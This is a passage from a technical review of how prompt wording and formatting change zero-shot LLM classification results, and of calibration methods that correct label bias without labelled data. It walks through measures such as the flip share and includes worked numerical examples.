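Rewording a prompt can easily change a definition by accident. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models zero-shot on MMLU exam questions after another model had either replaced words with synonyms or rearranged the sentences. Synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and rearrangement lowered it by 1.6. But the synonym replacement also changed the answer options. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". Maslow's theory is known only by the first name, so some of the 7.7-point drop probably reflects harder questions rather than sensitivity to wording. Renaming a category can change its meaning in the same way. For example, "hostile language" looks like a synonym for "hate speech" but covers many more texts.

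*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) treats vague definitions and prompt wording as separate sources of unstable labels. Camuffo and colleagues argue that a model given a vague definition falls back on surface features, such as how fluent or promotional a text sounds. Two paraphrases of the prompt can then produce different labels because neither defines the category clearly.

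### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the spread, the accuracy of the best prompt minus that of the worst. It tends to grow with the number of prompts. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected spread is about 3.1 standard deviations for ten prompts and 3.7 for twenty, so spreads from studies that test different numbers of prompts are not comparable. The standard deviation across prompts doesn't have this problem, but one very bad prompt can produce the same value as mild variation across all of them.

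People who compare models care more about rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two prompts put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. Kendall's W measures how well the rankings from many prompts agree, and ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

None of these measures shows how many individual labels change. Suppose two templates each sort 100 messages into two categories and label 90 correctly. If one template fails on messages 1 to 10 and the other on messages 11 to 20, they disagree on 20% of the messages, although the spread and standard deviation of their accuracy are both zero. If both fail on the same ten messages, they never disagree, because each message has only one possible wrong label. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

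The flip share measures this directly:

flip share(p, q) = (1/N) × number of texts that prompts p and q label differently

This measure is one minus the "pairwise agreement rate" in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026). Unlike the other measures, it doesn't require correct labels, so users can compute it on the texts they need to classify.

Scores can also move without changing the label. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take the model's answer under one prompt and measure how far its log-probability moves under another:

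sensitivity = average of |log P(answer | prompt 1) − log P(answer | prompt 2)| / number of tokens in the answer

For the chat version of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a paraphrase typically changed the answer's log probability per token by 0.13, and a new template changed it by 1.05. These correspond to changes in probability per token by factors of about 1.1 and nearly 3. A user who applies a probability threshold of 0.95 would notice these changes even if every label stayed the same.

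### The early evidence

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy changes when a prompt's formatting changes but its wording doesn't. For each of 53 tasks, the researchers randomly selected ten formats that varied in capitals, spaces, separators and numbering styles. These were few-shot tests, with one or five worked examples in every prompt. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

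In one task, the model had to say which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. LLaMA-2-7B was right 4% of the time when the prompt had colons after "passage" and "answer", and 83% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would have given about 25%, so the colons pushed the model toward wrong answers. Perhaps they made it give nearly every passage the same rare label.

Good formats were also hard to find by trial and error. When Sclar and colleagues made two small format changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

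*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of paraphrasing the instructions. GPT-3.5 rewrote the instructions for 25 of the study's 39 tasks, and the researchers discarded the faulty versions, leaving around 200 per task. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when every paraphrase ranks the models in the same order. On ten simple language tasks it was between 0.27 and 0.54, so the ranking depended heavily on the paraphrase. On 15 harder tasks it was between 0.63 and 0.87. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger one's by 46%.

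The study's most striking example is T0pp, a model that ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. But the researchers chose the two paraphrases that disagreed most, out of more than 15,000 possible pairs from 175 paraphrases, so the example shows how far a ranking can move rather than how far it usually does. Each accuracy also came from only 100 texts, so chance accounts for some of the changes in rank. On the harder tasks, an answer counted as right only if it matched the expected string exactly.

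### Newer models

Later models are also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 of them. The gap in MMLU accuracy between the best and worst separators was 16 to 29 points for four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For GPT-4o it was 46 points, from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?".

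The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance in GPT-4o's results, which the spread does not show. GPT-4o averaged 69% over the 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open models' spreads were only 2 to 10 points. A zero-shot prompt has no examples to separate, so these results apply to zero-shot classifiers only indirectly.

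*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) includes zero-shot tests of two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers altered the questions as well as the surrounding prompt, so the results also cover noise in the text to be classified. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

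| Model | Typos, split words, extra spaces | Padding around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaging individual words hurt all the models about equally, regardless of size. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of GPT-5's losses may be ordinary variation between runs. A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though this counts any swap, even between two nearly tied models.

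They also split the variance in correctness into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. If a model answers a question correctly under a share q of the prompt variants, the variance within that question is q(1 − q), and the prompt part is the average of this over all questions. Two variants picked at random differ in correctness on that question with probability 2q(1 − q), so the average share of questions on which they differ is twice the prompt part. A model that is right 90% of the time has a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If half of this comes from the prompts, as it did for most of the open-weight models, two random variants differ in correctness on an average of 9% of the questions. If a quarter does, they differ on 4.5%. The prompts' share of the variance was somewhat above a quarter for the commercial models.

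Labels seem to be less stable for the many categories with unclear boundaries than for exam questions, which have one right answer. Liu wrote 20 versions of a prompt that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a location. All of them listed the same six categories. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, ranged from 55% with the wording that began "If someone asks the following question" to 81% with the one that began "Examine the meaning of the question". On average, two wordings produced the same label for 71% of the questions, a flip share of 29%.

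When Liu had a model rate the truthfulness of political statements on a six-step scale, any two wordings of the prompt gave the same rating to only 46% to 71% of the statements. Average accuracy barely changed, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Liu found these results much steadier and concludes that factual knowledge makes a model less sensitive to wording, but the steady average again hides many changed ratings.

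Labels seem to change less with more detailed instructions and a newer model. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. GPT-5.4 reworded the long prompt three times, keeping every numeric threshold and rule. Between 11% and 16% of the labels changed. On the finer scale of exposure levels, at least 96% of the tasks stayed within one level of their original label, so most of the changes were probably borderline cases.

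Averages over models can also hide large differences between them. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation, rewording the policy cut Llama 3.1 8B's false alarm rate from 97% to 49% on a set that includes harmless but dangerous-sounding requests. The same rewording changed the rates for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B by three percentage points or less.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on the same questions with 12 prompt templates. They scored the open models' multiple-choice answers both by comparing the probabilities of the options, as in the usual readout, and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the model's written reply matched the correct answer.

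On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% when answers were scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, but this can't be right, because twelve numbers with a standard deviation of 0.005 lie at most 0.025 apart. It is probably a slip for 0.017. The judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

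This is good evidence against the most alarming figures. In their delimiter study, Su and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 44% for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, while the judge accepted 83% of the same model's answers. The set-ups differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests the delimiter study marked many correct answers as wrong.

The judge makes the averages stable, but individual answers are less stable. People checked Gemma's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice test under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions. These figures overstate the stability because two different wrong answers count as agreement.

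This method also can't be used to label new texts, because the judge needs the correct answer. A second model could instead read a free-text reply and report which category it names. That would avoid the errors of rigid text matching, but it wouldn't produce a token-based score, so anyone who needs one still depends on the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise.

Some of Gemma's instability in the 12-template test may come from templates that let it open with something other than the answer. A fixed opening phrase, like that of Cappelletti and colleagues, could reduce this. When Sclar and colleagues scored answers by matching their text, a single formatting edit moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases. That fell to 11% when they ranked the options by probability instead. Rigid text matching therefore explains part of the sensitivity they found, but a good deal remains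 without it.

### Are incomplete prompts to blame?

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute the sensitivity to prompts that leave out the task and the labels. Many studies borrowed their templates from the GPT-3 era, when a prompt for sentiment might contain just the review and the word "Sentiment:". Pecher and colleagues compared ten such minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and listed the labels, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts and by 2% to 3% across the fuller ones.

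This explanation overlaps with the one about scoring. Under the minimal prompts, the label words had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, because the prompts didn't make any of them a likely next word. A small change of wording can easily change which label has the highest probability. Listing the labels in the prompt raises their total probability and makes such a change less likely.

The results were less regular on the three text-classification sets, which are closer to what a zero-shot classifier does. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four subjects, every model was less accurate with the full prompts than with the minimal ones. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B were less accurate with the full prompts on all three sets. Most of these exceptions involved base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Pecher and colleagues suggest that such models may handle long instructions badly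 or have seen the datasets in training. Instruction-tuned versions were more accurate than base models with both kinds of prompt.

Stating the task and listing the labels is also not enough to keep results stable. All of Liu's wordings did both, but accuracy still varied by 26 points. They didn't define the categories, and "entity" and "description" are hard to tell apart by name alone. The prompts in *Global Automation Atlas* gave thresholds and rules, but 11% to 16% of the labels still changed. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different models and tasks, but the comparison suggests that complete prompts remove the worst failures and leave a smaller instability in texts near the boundary between categories.

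### Writing fuller prompts

The easiest remedy is to state the task, list the categories and define each one, including how to label borderline texts. Camuffo and colleagues recommend a practice from human rating, which is to describe concretely what qualifies for each point on a scale. A definition of spam might include unrequested offers from a real shop but exclude receipts from that shop.

The evidence for definitions is still indirect, because Pecher and colleagues varied the instructions and the list of labels but not the definitions. A badly chosen definition can also make results worse. Yin and colleagues found this with dictionary definitions, although they used a much older kind of model.

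In tests by Pecher and colleagues, adding two worked examples per category reduced sensitivity most consistently. Chatterjee and colleagues found that even one example usually helped. But adding examples makes the classifier few-shot, and someone has to supply the labelled examples.

### Averaging over prompts

Another remedy is to run several paraphrases and combine the results. This makes more sense than searching for the best wording if no wording is best on every text. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that tested four models, found that a single wording was rarely best or worst throughout. On average, 54% of the variability at the level of single texts came from particular combinations of wording and text, and errors of this kind partly cancel when several wordings are combined.

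Suppose 80% of reasonable wordings would label a certain message as spam. Two wordings picked at random would give it different labels 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A majority vote among five random wordings would label it spam 94% of the time, so two separate votes would differ only 11% of the time. If the wordings are evenly split, voting doesn't reduce the disagreement, which is reasonable for a message that really is borderline.

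Liu tested voting across prompt wordings with GPT-4o mini on the question-sorting task. Average agreement rose from 71% between single prompts to nearly 90% between votes of five wordings and 95% between votes of ten. Some of that increase may come from overlap, because two random groups of ten drawn from the same 20 wordings share five on average. Accuracy also rose by about 9%. Liu warns that voting can't remove an error that most of the wordings share.

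When each prompt returns a score, averaging the scores keeps more information than counting votes. It also has a guaranteed benefit for the Brier score. For scores s(1) to s(k) and an outcome y of 0 or 1:

average of (s(j) − y)² = (average score − y)² + variance of the scores

If two wordings give a spam message scores of 0.9 and 0.5, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average score of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower by 0.04, the variance of the two scores. The squared error of the average score is therefore never higher than the average squared error of the individual wordings, though one wording may still do better. Averaging doesn't make the scores calibrated. If every wording scores messages 0.2 too high, the average is also 0.2 too high. Running k wordings takes k times as much compute as running one.

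### Reporting a range

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of accuracy over plausible formats instead of a single figure. They also give a method for estimating that range without testing every format in full. It uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, testing formats on small batches of texts and returning more often to those whose accuracy looks extreme. With 320 formats, it estimated the spread to within two points using 5% of the full computation. The GPT-3.5 tests cost less than $10 per task on average.

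Mizrahi and colleagues suggest measuring average performance over paraphrases to judge how robust a model is, and performance under the best prompt if a developer will tune the prompt. The choice of measure can change how models compare. In their tests on simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 under the best prompts but did worse on average.

Both figures require correct labels. A user without them can still run five or ten paraphrases of the prompt on a few hundred texts and report the flip share and how much each category's share changes. Texts whose labels flip are also good candidates for a person to read.

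### Choosing the best prompt

Labelling a few texts by hand and keeping the prompt that does best on them often improves accuracy. The result is no longer zero-shot in the strict sense of Yin and colleagues, however, because the labels determine which prompt is used, even though none of them appears in it. Treating such a prompt as if it had used no labels gives it an unfair advantage in a comparison with a trained classifier.

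The winning prompt's accuracy on those texts will also be too high. Suppose 20 wordings are all exactly 72% accurate, and a user tests each on 50 labelled texts. Chance alone moves each result by about 6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 84% on average, 12 points above its true accuracy. Errors on the same texts tend to coincide, which makes the bias smaller, but an unbiased estimate still requires labelled texts that weren't used to choose the prompt. A user with a few hundred labels could also train a small classifier. Good formats transfer poorly between models, so a user who changes models has to choose again.

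Pecher and colleagues found that prompts that gave the label words higher probabilities tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.53 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.34 for Llama 2 13B. This could help in choosing prompts without labelled examples. However, the correlations seem to combine minimal and full prompts, so they may mostly reflect the difference between the two kinds and be less useful for choosing among ten complete prompts. Wiegreffe and colleagues also showed that a high total probability on the label words doesn't guarantee accuracy. It seems safer to use the probabilities to discard prompts that the model plainly fails to follow, and to average over the rest.

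## Why do models favour certain labels, and can this be corrected without labelled data?

Averaging over prompts does not remove errors that all the prompts share, and label bias is often one of them. Label bias is a preference for certain labels that does not come from the text, such as a tendency to choose "spam" regardless of the message. Several methods estimate this bias from unlabelled texts, or without any texts, and then divide it out of the scores. These methods greatly improved some older models. The gains are smaller and less consistent with instruction-tuned models, and every method relies on an assumption that can fail.

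### Where the preference comes from

One cause is that models tend to favour label words that are more common. DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, has 14 categories of equal size, yet Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between how common a category's name is and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67.

Newer evidence suggests that word frequency is a poor guide to which labels a model will favour. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on film reviews, half of them positive. They replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with other pairs of opposites, and gave eight labelled examples in the prompt to show what each word stood for. All five models could use "strong" and "weak" as labels, but with "kind" and "cruel", four of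 the five answered "kind" for at least 99% of the reviews.

Guo and Yuan tried 20 word pairs. They found 14 cases where a model kept choosing one word of a pair and one of the two words was clearly more common, but the model chose the more common word in only seven of them. The model's preference before it saw any examples predicted the bias better, matching its direction in 33 of 45 cases.

The subject of the texts can also bias a model towards a label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) replaced a tweet with random words and had GPT-J, an open model from 2021, choose between "neutral" and "hate". GPT-J showed no preference when the words were random English, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when they were drawn at random from a hate-speech dataset, even though the two categories were almost equally common in that dataset. Fei and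 colleagues call this domain-label bias. They suggest that a model might likewise favour "sick" over "healthy" for medical notes, because most such notes are about sick people. On the datasets where this bias was strongest, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing.

Label length also biases the model's choices. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, measured this effect on ten Yahoo topics with Llama 3.1 8B. Summing the log-probabilities of each label's tokens made the model choose short names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Averaging them instead made it favour names with predictable endings, such as "Business & Finance".

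Worked examples in a few-shot prompt add biases of their own. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured the most common label among the examples and the label of the last example. With three positive examples followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. The majority effect may be weaker than this suggests, because in a later test on 197 two-way tasks, with eight examples in each prompt, label bias hardly grew until at least seven of the eight had the same label. A zero-shot prompt avoids both effects, but adding examples to make the labels more stable can introduce them.

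Label bias persists in more recent models. *RBCorr* (2026) reports that all the models it tested moderately favoured "No" in yes-or-no tasks and strongly favoured option 1 in entailment tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B never chose option 2. Because the entailment options were numbered, part of this preference may be for the number or its place in the list. Larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly.

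### Measuring label bias

Counting how often a model gives each label is not enough to show bias, because the categories may really be unequal. Accuracy can hide it too: on a balanced set, a model that always answers "kind" is right half the time, just like one that guesses at random. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, therefore used two measures that require labelled texts. The first looks at the scores:

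BiasScore = ½ × Σ |average score(y) − 1/K|

K is the number of categories. Reif and Schwartz average the scores within each true category and then across categories, so common categories count no more than rare ones. The BiasScore is 0 if every label gets the same average score. With two labels, an average of 0.75 for one and 0.25 for the other gives a BiasScore of 0.25.

The other measure looks at the labels. It is the relative standard deviation, or RSD, of accuracy across the categories:

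RSD = √( (1/K) × Σ (accuracy(i) − accuracy)² ) / accuracy

Here accuracy(i) is the accuracy on texts whose true category is i, and accuracy without an index is the accuracy on all texts. A small bias in the scores can decide every label. Suppose half the messages are spam and a classifier gives every message a score of 0.55 for "spam". The BiasScore is only 0.05, but the classifier labels every message "spam", so its accuracy is 100% on spam and 0% on the rest, and the RSD is 1.

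Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families, using 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With no examples or two examples in the prompt, the RSD was at least 0.6, and around 0.9 for base models. A classifier has an RSD of 0.6 if, for example, it correctly labels 96% of the items in one category and 24% of those in another, equally common category. Eight examples reduced the RSD to about 0.4, and adding more hardly helped.

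Instruction tuning lowered the RSD but often raised the BiasScore. The tuned models did well on more categories, but their average scores moved further from uniform. Considerable bias remained even when the labels were interchangeable, such as the letters A to D. Some of the RSD is probably unrelated to label bias, since one category can be harder to recognise than another. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are probably too high for current ones.

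### Dividing out the bias

All the corrections below come from one formula. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a category given a text is proportional to how well the text fits the category, multiplied by how common the category is. A biased model in effect uses the wrong figure for how common the category is. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, divide that figure out and put the right one in its place:

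corrected(y) = [p(y) × π(y) / b(y)] / Σ [p(y′) × π(y′) / b(y′)]

Here p(y) is the score from the usual readout, b(y) is an estimate of the score the model gives the category regardless of the text, and π(y) is the category's base rate. The sum runs over all categories y′ and makes the corrected scores add up to 1. Users who don't know the base rates usually treat all categories as equally common. The π terms then cancel, which leaves p(y)/b(y), rescaled to add up to 1.

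Suppose a model labels reviews as positive or negative, and gives "positive" a score of 0.7 when the review is just "N/A". A real review gets 0.6, which is mildly positive but lower than the score for "N/A". Dividing the real review's scores by the "N/A" scores gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for negative. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the positive score is 0.86 / (0.86 + 1.33) = 0.39, so the label changes to negative.

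If the user knows that 80% of the reviews are positive, the two numbers become 0.86 × 0.8 = 0.69 and 1.33 × 0.2 = 0.27. The corrected score is then 0.72, so the label is positive again. It is positive for any base rate above 61%, so the label depends on the base rate, which has to come from a source other than the model or the review.

With two categories, the correction just moves the cut-off. If the categories are equally common, the cut-off moves from 0.5 to b, which is 0.7 here. If 80% of the texts are positive, it moves to 0.37. The order of the texts doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same. The correction can therefore help only if the model's scores already separate the categories but the cut-off is wrong, as with GPT-3 and the prompt whose best cut-off was 0.68.

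The methods differ mainly in how they estimate b:

| Method | Estimate of the bias | Needs unlabelled texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Average score over a few placeholders, such as "N/A" | No |
| Domain-context calibration | Average score over strings of random words from the texts | Yes |
| Batch calibration | Average score over the texts themselves | Yes |
| Normalised contextual calibration | Average score over placeholders, with every label's score adjusted for length | No |

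### Placeholders and random words

A placeholder such as "N/A" is a content-free input: it should give the model no reason to prefer any category. Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which puts such an input into the template in place of the text and treats the resulting scores as the bias. They averaged the scores over three placeholders: "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. This takes three extra runs per prompt, however many texts there are, and changing the prompt's wording requires a new estimate.

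Their main experiment covered several sizes of GPT-3. For the largest, with no examples in the prompt, the correction raised average accuracy on six classification tasks from 45.5% to 62.1%. Accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBpedia and from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News. It improved on five of the six tasks and did not change on the other, an entailment task. The choice of placeholder mattered less than whether a correction was used. In a separate zero-shot comparison on AG News, accuracy was 48.5% without a correction, between 57.3% and 65.5% with single placeholders, and 66.5% with the average of three.

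A placeholder such as "N/A" has no subject, so it can't be used to measure a bias that comes from the subject of the texts. Domain-context calibration, from Fei and colleagues, replaces the placeholder with a string of random words from the texts to be labelled. The string is as long as an average text but doesn't form a sentence, so it should contain the subject's vocabulary without favouring a category. Fei and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 such strings and found that about 50 unlabelled texts provided enough words.

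Across 24 datasets, with eight examples in each prompt, GPT-J's average macro F1 was 0.49 without a correction, 0.50 with contextual calibration and 0.59 with domain-context calibration. On the hate-speech tweets, the corresponding scores were 0.33, 0.36 and 0.61. Part of the gain came from replacing "N/A" with random English words, and using more words helped further. But on the hate-speech tweets, GPT-J still answered "hate" too often with random English words, and only words from the dataset removed this bias.

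Giving the categories names unrelated to the subject also avoids this bias, but it is better to keep the informative names and correct the bias. When Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with the letters X and Y, the domain-label bias disappeared. Once domain-context calibration had removed their bias, though, the original names did better, because meaningful names also give the model information about the task.

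### The average over real texts

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's average score for each category over the unlabelled texts, rather than its scores on placeholders or random words. This requires no extra runs, because the user needs those scores anyway. About ten texts were enough for good results, and when texts arrive one at a time, a running average can replace the fixed batch.

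This average can be taken in two ways. Zhou and colleagues average log-probabilities and subtract the result, which is the same as dividing by the geometric mean of the probabilities. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes this version with a final rescaling that makes the scores add up to 1. Estienne and colleagues divide by the ordinary mean instead, which is easier to follow in examples. They also derived a refined version that repeats the correction until each category's average corrected score equals its assumed base rate. In their tests with GPT-2 XL, a few dozen unlabelled texts were enough to do about as well as a correction fitted on labelled ones.

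Zhou and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 on 13 language tasks, most of which involve a pair of texts, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. With one example per category in the prompt, correcting for label bias raised the small version's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% and the large version's from 75.2% to 81.1%. With no examples, the small version improved only from 63.0% to 64.1%, so much of the benefit came from removing biases that the examples had introduced.

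*Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provides a zero-shot comparison on instruction-tuned models, using 13 tasks that involve pairs of texts, such as entailment and judging whether a text supports a claim. The table shows its averages beside the other zero-shot results. Figures are accuracy or macro F1 in percent, and only those in the same row are comparable because the tasks differ.

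| Model and tasks | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, six classification tasks | 45.5 | 62.1 | – | – |
| GPT-J, three sets of tweets | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 | – |
| GPT-3 175B, three sets of tweets | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 | – |
| PaLM 2-S, 13 tasks | 63.0 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, 13 text-pair tasks | 60.4 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
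| Llama 2 7B Chat, 13 text-pair tasks | 42.3 | 44.4 | 47.2 | 50.7 |

Contextual calibration made GPT-3 much better on one group of tasks but much worse on the tweets about hate, irony and offence. Domain-context calibration worked well on those tweets but not for PaLM 2. Batch calibration was the best correction in each of the three comparisons that included it, but two of its gains were below two points. On the 279 tasks of Reif and Schwartz, contextual calibration brought little or no improvement and made the bias of instruction-tuned models substantially worse. Domain-context calibration helped mainly when the prompt had few examples or none.

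The strongest evidence for batch calibration comes from Guo and Yuan's word pairs. With eight examples in the prompt, the model gave nearly every text the same label in 45 combinations of model and word pair. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of these. Batch calibration rebalanced the labels in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores held no information about the text, so the balanced labels were no better than guesses. However, half of the texts were positive by design, and batch calibration assumes this balance.

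### Long labels

Contextual calibration was designed for single-token label names, and Zhao and colleagues used only the first token of longer ones. That token can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative", which start with the same word. The method can be extended to whole names by dividing a name's probability after the text by its probability after the placeholder, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that this can give very poor results.

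Dividing a label name's probability after the text by its probability after a placeholder such as "N/A" can favour long names, because small differences in token probability multiply over the tokens. Suppose each token of a name is twice as likely after an ordinary sentence as after "N/A", because the prompt looks more like normal prose. The ratio is then 2 for a one-token name and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for a ten-token name, so the longest name can win on every text.

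Contextual calibration can give a high score to an irrelevant label that the model rated as very unlikely. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense added the opening lines of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a sixth label alongside five ordinary sentiment labels. The text to classify said that a product had changed the writer's life for the better. Llama 3.1 8B gave the Dickens passage a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, but contextual calibration raised its score to 0.99.

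Their remedy, normalised contextual calibration, takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities before dividing. For a name of n tokens:

score(y) = p(y | text)^(1/n) / p(y | placeholder)^(1/n)

The denominator is an average over five placeholders. A ten-token name whose tokens are each twice as likely now gets a ratio of 2, the same as a one-token name whose token is twice as likely. In the Dickens example, "very positive" ranks first with 0.81 and the passage falls to 0.04.

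Their main experiment used eight datasets with between 4 and 150 categories and five models. The table gives average macro F1 with no examples in the prompt:

| Model | Summed log-probability | Length-normalised | Contextual calibration | Normalised contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.281 | 0.232 | 0.034 | 0.424 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.168 | 0.049 | 0.367 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.302 | 0.335 | 0.058 | 0.441 |
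| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.306 | 0.249 | 0.057 | 0.467 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.320 | 0.308 | 0.070 | 0.476 |

Without length normalisation, contextual calibration did worse than no correction for every model. On AG News, all five models scored exactly 0.10, the same as a classifier that gives every story the same label (its F1 is 0.4 for that label and 0 for the other three, which averages 0.10). On most of the datasets with more categories, the scores were also close to those from always predicting one label.

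When a model scores whole label names, adjusting for their length matters more than the choice of bias estimate. With five examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.222 with ordinary batch calibration and 0.659 with a length-normalised version, close to the 0.635 it reached with length-normalised contextual calibration. Anyone who scores whole names should therefore adjust for length before dividing by any bias estimate.

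These gains may be smaller when the prompt lists the categories, which the prompts in this experiment did not do. On the two smallest label sets, the five examples covered all or nearly all the categories, and the correction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores, for instance from 0.838 to 0.780 on AG News. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that the examples had already shown the model the possible labels. A zero-shot prompt that lists the categories also does this, but they did not test one. The method also requires the probability of every token in every category name, while commercial interfaces that give token probabilities typically return only the 20 most likely tokens.

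### When "N/A" is not neutral

Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model would give a placeholder the same score for every category, which is doubtful in tasks with two texts. One of Zhou and colleagues' datasets, QNLI, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the two texts are identical, so the model may reasonably favour "entailment". Contextual calibration treats this preference as bias and penalises "entailment" on every real pair. For the smaller PaLM 2 model, with one example per category, it lowered accuracy on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%. Calibrating with random words instead lowered accuracy to 65.6%, while batch calibration raised it to 82.5%. The larger model gained five points from contextual calibration on the same data, so the harm is hard to predict.

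Li and colleagues saw similar failures without any examples in the prompt. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model from Microsoft, from 58.9% to 36.6% on one three-way entailment dataset and from 39.3% to 10.7% on another. Guessing would give about 33%, so the corrected model was well below chance on the second dataset.

Placeholders can mislead with single texts too. Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" on sentiment tasks left it leaning towards "positive", while correcting with random English words did not. Reif and Schwartz suspect that placeholders and random words work badly for instruction-tuned models because such models rarely saw inputs like these in training. A chat model might also give most of its probability to a reply that there is no text to classify. That would leave little for the label words, so their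 total probability on the placeholder is worth checking before relying on the correction.

All of these methods also assume that the bias is the same for every text, and Li and colleagues show that this assumption can fail too. In tasks that compare two texts, Mistral 7B Instruct often gave the same wrong answer from one text alone as it did from both. On SciTail, a set of science questions, more than 90% of its errors matched its answer from the second text alone. This bias changes from pair to pair, so one fixed number per category can't remove it. Their method divides the model's scores for the pair by its scores for each text separately. It did better than the simpler corrections on most of their datasets, but needs two extra runs for every pair.

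### When the categories are not equally common

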